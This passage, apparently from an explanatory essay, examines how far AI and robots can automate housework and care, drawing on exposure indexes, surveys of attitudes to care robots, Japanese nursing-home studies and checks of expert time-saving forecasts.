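Frey and Osborne have since revised part of their argument. In 2013 they thought jobs that needed social intelligence were safe, partly because chatbots were still so bad at passing for human. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), they accept that this has changed. They now think AI can potentially do any task that a person can do remotely. They expect meeting in person, and long relationships that depend on it, to keep their value, since language models "don't have bodies".

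This divides care work itself into tasks that are easier and harder to automate. Helping a child with fractions can be done over a screen, so it counts as automatable, while dressing a toddler does not. Conversation with a lonely parent is harder to classify. A chatbot can talk with the parent, but it can't replace a visit from a son or daughter if the visit is what matters.

Frey and Osborne still regard physical work in unpredictable surroundings as relatively safe from automation, and one of their reasons is close to Hertog's point about handling a child. They argue that AI will spread more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because a fatal accident can't be undone the way a bad paragraph can be deleted. Their case also rested partly on a suspicion that language models were already close to their limits. Much more capable models have come out since, which weakens the case mainly for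 work that consists of talking.

They also criticise the practice of counting how many of a job's tasks a machine can do. Electric streetlights, eventually controlled from substations, made the lamplighter unnecessary without copying the lamplighter's tasks, so counting those tasks would not have predicted the change. Housework has a similar history, since a washing machine doesn't copy somebody scrubbing at a tub. It is harder to think of a redesign that would make looking after a two-year-old unnecessary, which may be a better argument for Hertog's claim than any of the scores.

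Newer indexes still count tasks, but for a narrower purpose. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) produced an index for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. They asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far generative AI could automate tasks in their own occupational group, had experts review the answers, and trained an AI model on the results to score the tasks of occupations worldwide. Clerical jobs were the most exposed. About one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the highest category. Gmyrek and colleagues expect the technology to change most jobs rather than replace them.

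Domestic cleaners are near the bottom of this index. Singulariki's *Domestic Cleaners and Helpers*, a web page that presents the ILO's results job by job, gives them 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the "not exposed" band. Frey and Osborne gave maids 0.69. The two numbers are compatible because the ILO index covers only generative AI, which is software that produces things like text and images. It leaves out robots, which matter most for the physical parts of housework and care, such as vacuuming the floor or lifting an elderly man out of bed. A low score for home carers on such an index would therefore not show that their work is hard to automate.

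## What surveys and machines in use show

The panel's forecasts mixed what machines can do with what the experts thought families would accept. Researchers have asked people about acceptance directly, and most surveys show that people are warier of machines for care than for cleaning or lifting. But the answers vary a great deal with the kind of care and how researchers ask the question.

### Attitudes to robot care

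*Silicon caregivers* (2024), by Hertog and the sociologists Leah Ruppanner and Brendan Churchill of the University of Melbourne, examines attitudes to care robots. It uses 2017 responses to Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, from 13,839 people aged 20 to 59 in 28 countries. They rated how they would feel if a robot looked after them and kept them company once they were old or frail, from 1 ("totally uncomfortable") to 10 ("totally comfortable").

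The average was 4.4, about a point below the middle of the scale. Thirty-one percent of women and 25 percent of men rejected the idea outright by choosing 1, but a third of women and about four in ten men chose 6 or higher.

Comfort with robot care was higher among men, younger adults, people with more education, and people in professional, managerial or other white-collar jobs. It was also higher among people who had used a robot at home, presumably a vacuum cleaner in most cases. In one of the models, their odds of giving a higher rating were about 60 percent greater. But people who like robots are more likely to buy one, so owning a robot vacuum may not change anyone's mind.

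People were more comfortable with care robots in regions where more women have paid jobs, and less comfortable in countries that spend more on old-age support. Hertog and colleagues suggest that people don't want robots where human care is plentiful, and that acceptance may reflect "a lack of other options, rather than a genuine preference". In 2019, 45 percent of people over 55 in the EU who needed care said they lacked assistance. If people accept robots because they lack other help, machines could take over more of older people's care even if people don't come to like the idea.

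The question does not separate physical help from conversation, so someone who would welcome a robot's help getting out of bed but wouldn't want to talk to it cannot answer it well. The sample also excludes everyone over 59, the group closest to needing such care, and the study does not compare care with housework.

Shi and her colleagues made that comparison in a UK vignette experiment, which she described in her 2025 talk. Respondents imagined themselves in a household with a given income and hours of paid work and housework, and rated how likely they would be to use smart technology for a task, hire somebody, do it themselves or ask their partner. Because the researchers choose the details of each scenario, such as the robot's price and the minutes it saves, they can tell how each detail affects the answers.

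People who lived with a partner were quite willing to use technology for housework but much less willing to use it for care, except for teaching a child. Single people showed no significant willingness to use it for teaching. Shi analysed the teaching answers in more detail and found that price was the most consistent influence. Both groups were less willing the more the robot cost. Among people living with a partner, those who worked longer hours were more willing, and men were more willing than women.

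The panel also made an exception for teaching, giving it the highest automation forecast of the five care tasks. People may be willing to use machines where machines work well, or the experts may have guessed what people would want. This match makes it harder to treat the forecasts as purely technical.

A more recent survey found an even wider gap between care and cleaning. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries. Only 12 percent of the adults would choose a robot over a human to care for the sick, the elderly or children, the lowest figure for any task. Half would choose a robot to clean shared spaces, and 68 percent would choose one for heavy lifting. The children answered similarly, with 16 percent choosing a robot for care. Hexagon sells measurement and automation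 technology to industry, so it benefits from the message that robots belong in factories. The questions about these tasks concerned workplaces. When asked about robots at home, 63 percent of adults in China said they would be comfortable with one, compared with 32 percent in the UK.

Older people in Japan were far more favourable to robots in care when researchers asked a different question. *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a paper by Bertrand Achou and colleagues, who surveyed 4,314 people aged 55 to 75. Respondents chose between two nursing homes that were identical except that one used robots and other technology for much of the care in one area. The researchers picked that area at random from communication, monitoring and help with moving around. Sixty-five percent preferred the home with robots. Acceptance was highest for help with moving and lowest for communication.

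The two surveys differ in country, age group and what people would have to give up. Hexagon's respondents chose a human or a robot for care as a whole, whereas Achou's respondents kept human carers for everything outside the one area. Their answers fit Hertog's point about company better than her point about intimate physical tasks, at least for adults. They also fit Hester's proposal that machines should do the lifting while people do the talking.

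Hester would also have robots bathe and dress people. Carers seem less willing to accept this than robotic lifting, though both are physical work. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, cite a survey of family carers in Hungary who welcomed robots that help people move but hesitated over feeding and personal care. Nursing staff in other research had similar reservations about bathing and feeding.

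Many parents also prefer doing childcare themselves to leaving it to another person. Hertog and colleagues cite research showing that women are most likely to pay for help with routine tasks such as cooking, cleaning and shopping, while keeping more emotional tasks such as childcare for themselves. A good nanny can do the work, so ability isn't the obstacle. Parents who are reluctant to leave their children with a capable person would presumably be at least as reluctant to leave them with a capable robot.

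### Robots in nursing homes

Japan has subsidised care robots for nursing homes since 2015, so researchers have been able to study them in use. In his 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, James Wright found that robots in Japanese care homes added tasks for staff. Hertog, Ruppanner and Churchill cite him when they call the usefulness of care robots in institutions "doubtful". Vogt and Koenig, who did fieldwork in Japan in 2019, found that care facilities were introducing robots "only reluctantly".

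Economists who measure staffing have reached more favourable conclusions. Eggleston and colleagues analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, about a quarter of which used at least one robot. The most common were monitoring devices that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. Under 8 percent of homes had robots for lifting and transferring residents, and about 3 percent had robots that help with bathing.

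To estimate how robots affect staffing in nursing homes, Eggleston and colleagues used differences between prefectures, Japan's regional governments, in how many robots each planned to subsidise. Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that can't find staff may be more likely to buy them. A generous plan made homes more likely to buy a robot but, they argue, did not otherwise affect how many people the homes employed. They estimate that having robots raised the number of care workers by about 28 percent and nurses by about 39 percent. The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who are often part-time or on temporary contracts. Robots also made homes less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

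The direction of this result is more believable than its size. In the simple comparison, homes with robots had only about 4 percent more care workers, a difference that was not statistically significant. An increase of more than a quarter is a lot to attribute to robots, especially when the most common kind only monitors residents. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found a much weaker relationship in surveys from 2020 and 2022. They report in their research brief for the Cato Institute that doubling a home's monitoring robots was associated with about 3 percent more caregiving staff, or 1.2 extra people.

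In the later surveys, robots performed a larger share of communication, mobility and transfer tasks as homes adopted more of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that care workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks. Homes with more robots used restraints less and had fewer cases of bedsores. But homes using robots that help residents move about had more falls, the kind of accident that makes safety so important in care.

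Wright and the economists could both be right. Eggleston and colleagues themselves note that robots can create work, because somebody has to maintain them, fix technical problems and help residents use them. A robot may add these tasks and still reduce the strain on a care worker's back. Higher staffing could mean that the robots created more work, but a home that finds it easier to keep its staff probably hasn't made their jobs much harder.

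Staff numbers are a poor measure of how much care can be automated. If a lifting robot saves a care worker an hour and she spends it talking to residents, the robot has automated an hour of care even though the home employs as many people as before. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so they could not tell whether residents received more or less human care per day. Their closest measure of time saved comes from a Japanese government survey, in which 32 percent of workers who had used monitoring robots said they now visited residents' rooms less often.

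Even that saving may not carry over to families. A nursing home can use one monitoring system for several beds, but someone looking after a parent has only one person to monitor.

### Machines as company

Respondents in Japan wanted company from machines less than any other part of care, and Hertog has argued that machines can't easily match human company. But Eggleston and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that robots can improve older people's mood, ease their loneliness and increase their social interaction.

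This suggests that machines can provide some of the company people want, but it doesn't show that they can replace human caregivers. Someone may enjoy a robot's company and still want just as many visits from family.

It also doesn't show that a carer saved any time. If an elderly man talks to a chatbot while his daughter is asleep, she saves none. She saves time only if she would otherwise have talked to him and now does something else. Even then, she may not see talking with her father as work to be saved. What comforts an older person is also weak evidence about childcare, for which the panel's forecasts were lowest.

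Eggleston and colleagues also cite a study in which communication robots eased the burden on care workers during night shifts, when few staff are awake to answer a restless resident. Emmer De Albuquerque Green is director of research at the Institute for Ethics in AI, where Hertog also works. In *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, she warns that access to compassionate human support may be at risk if policy makers treat technology as the answer to loneliness and a shortage of carers. Care workers in an Oxford project told her and her colleagues that they feared heavier workloads and unpaid hours learning to use new systems.

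Hertog has recently studied the digital monitoring of children, which could save parents time or take up more of it. An app that shows where a child is may save a parent a walk to the school gate, but it also gives the parent something new to check all day.

### Machines in ordinary homes

Care robots have also reached a few private homes, though the help they give can be modest. The Associated Press story *As the U.S. faces a worsening shortage of care for the elderly* (2026) describes Robbie, a robot that rolls into Brenda and Brian Marquis's living room several times a day and asks Brian, who is 59, whether he wants to exercise. The reminder is useful, especially if his wife would otherwise have to give it, but it saves her far less time than a machine that could lift or wash him would.

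Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for much longer, but even one that works may not save its owner much time. Oda interviewed 30 married women in Japan about theirs. Mothers with full-time jobs mostly treated the robot as a tool and were satisfied if they spent less time cleaning. But they had to tidy the floor before each run and tape down the carpets, because the robot had knocked over plants and sucked up rugs.

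Other women, mostly mothers at home, used the robot to get cleaner floors rather than to save time, often because a baby had started crawling. Some ran it only when they could watch it, and one found it "super charming" when it got stuck and called for help. In a third group of households, the children rushed to clear up their things when the robot beeped, so their mothers nagged them less until the novelty wore off. Husbands rarely took on a lasting share of the work.

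The tidying and the carpet tape are new work, so these women saved less time than the robot spent cleaning for them. The panel's forecasts leave out this new work. The woman who enjoys watching her robot is a different case, because she chooses to stay in the room.

### Checking the five-year forecasts

The target dates for the panel's five-year forecasts have now passed. The experts expected that by late 2025 to mid-2026 technology could save 45 percent of the time spent on grocery shopping, 34 percent of that spent on cleaning and 12 percent of that spent on physical childcare.

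The panel's figures are estimates of how much time technology could save on a task if people used it. Official time-use surveys record how long people actually spend on the task, so they can show much smaller falls even if the estimates are right, mainly because most households don't buy a machine as soon as it works. The Roomba went on sale in Japan in 2002, but according to Oda, only 7.2 percent of households there had a robot vacuum cleaner by 2021.

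Suppose that a new robot saved its owners the full 34 percent of their cleaning time, and that 7.2 percent of households owned one. Average cleaning time across the country would then fall by

0.072 × 34 percent ≈ 2.4 percent

For somebody who cleans for half an hour a day, that is about 43 seconds. Even if the technology met the forecast exactly, a time-use survey would be unlikely to detect it.

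People who buy the machine may use it to do more housework. Hertog and colleagues note that earlier appliances such as washing machines saved some time but also raised standards of hygiene and created new kinds of domestic work. Over the long run, the time saved seems to have exceeded the time added. They cite *Housework Now Takes Much Less Time*, Jonathan Gershuny and Teresa Harms's study of how American rural women used their time over 85 years. But five years is a short period in which to look for such a change, and this five-year period began during a pandemic that kept many families at home.

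Childcare is even harder to check, because parents may spend the time they save on housework with their children. Japanese advertisers have long counted on this. Oda describes how Panasonic first advertised dishwashers as more efficient, had little success, and went back to presenting them as a way to have more time for children. If parents do use the time that way, time-use surveys will show housework falling and childcare rising. This could happen even if machines were equally good at both, because parents would rather be with their children than wash up, so the survey results alone would not be enough to support Hertog's claim.

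A fairer test would give ordinary households the best equipment on sale in 2026 and time each task with and without it. There is some reason to doubt that the results would match the forecasts for tasks that need hands. In June 2026 ABC News still considered helpful, lifelike home robots a distant prospect, so such robots are unlikely to have provided much of the expected time saving in cleaning or physical childcare. But simpler devices also count, and a better robot vacuum could save a good deal of cleaning time.

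Grocery shopping can be automated without a robot in the home. Software can fill the basket and a delivery can replace the trip, so the household only has to check the order and put the food away. The time saved depends on how the household shopped before. A family that used to drive to the supermarket every week could save well over the forecast 45 percent, while one that already had its groceries delivered in 2020 could save only the few minutes it spends choosing them.
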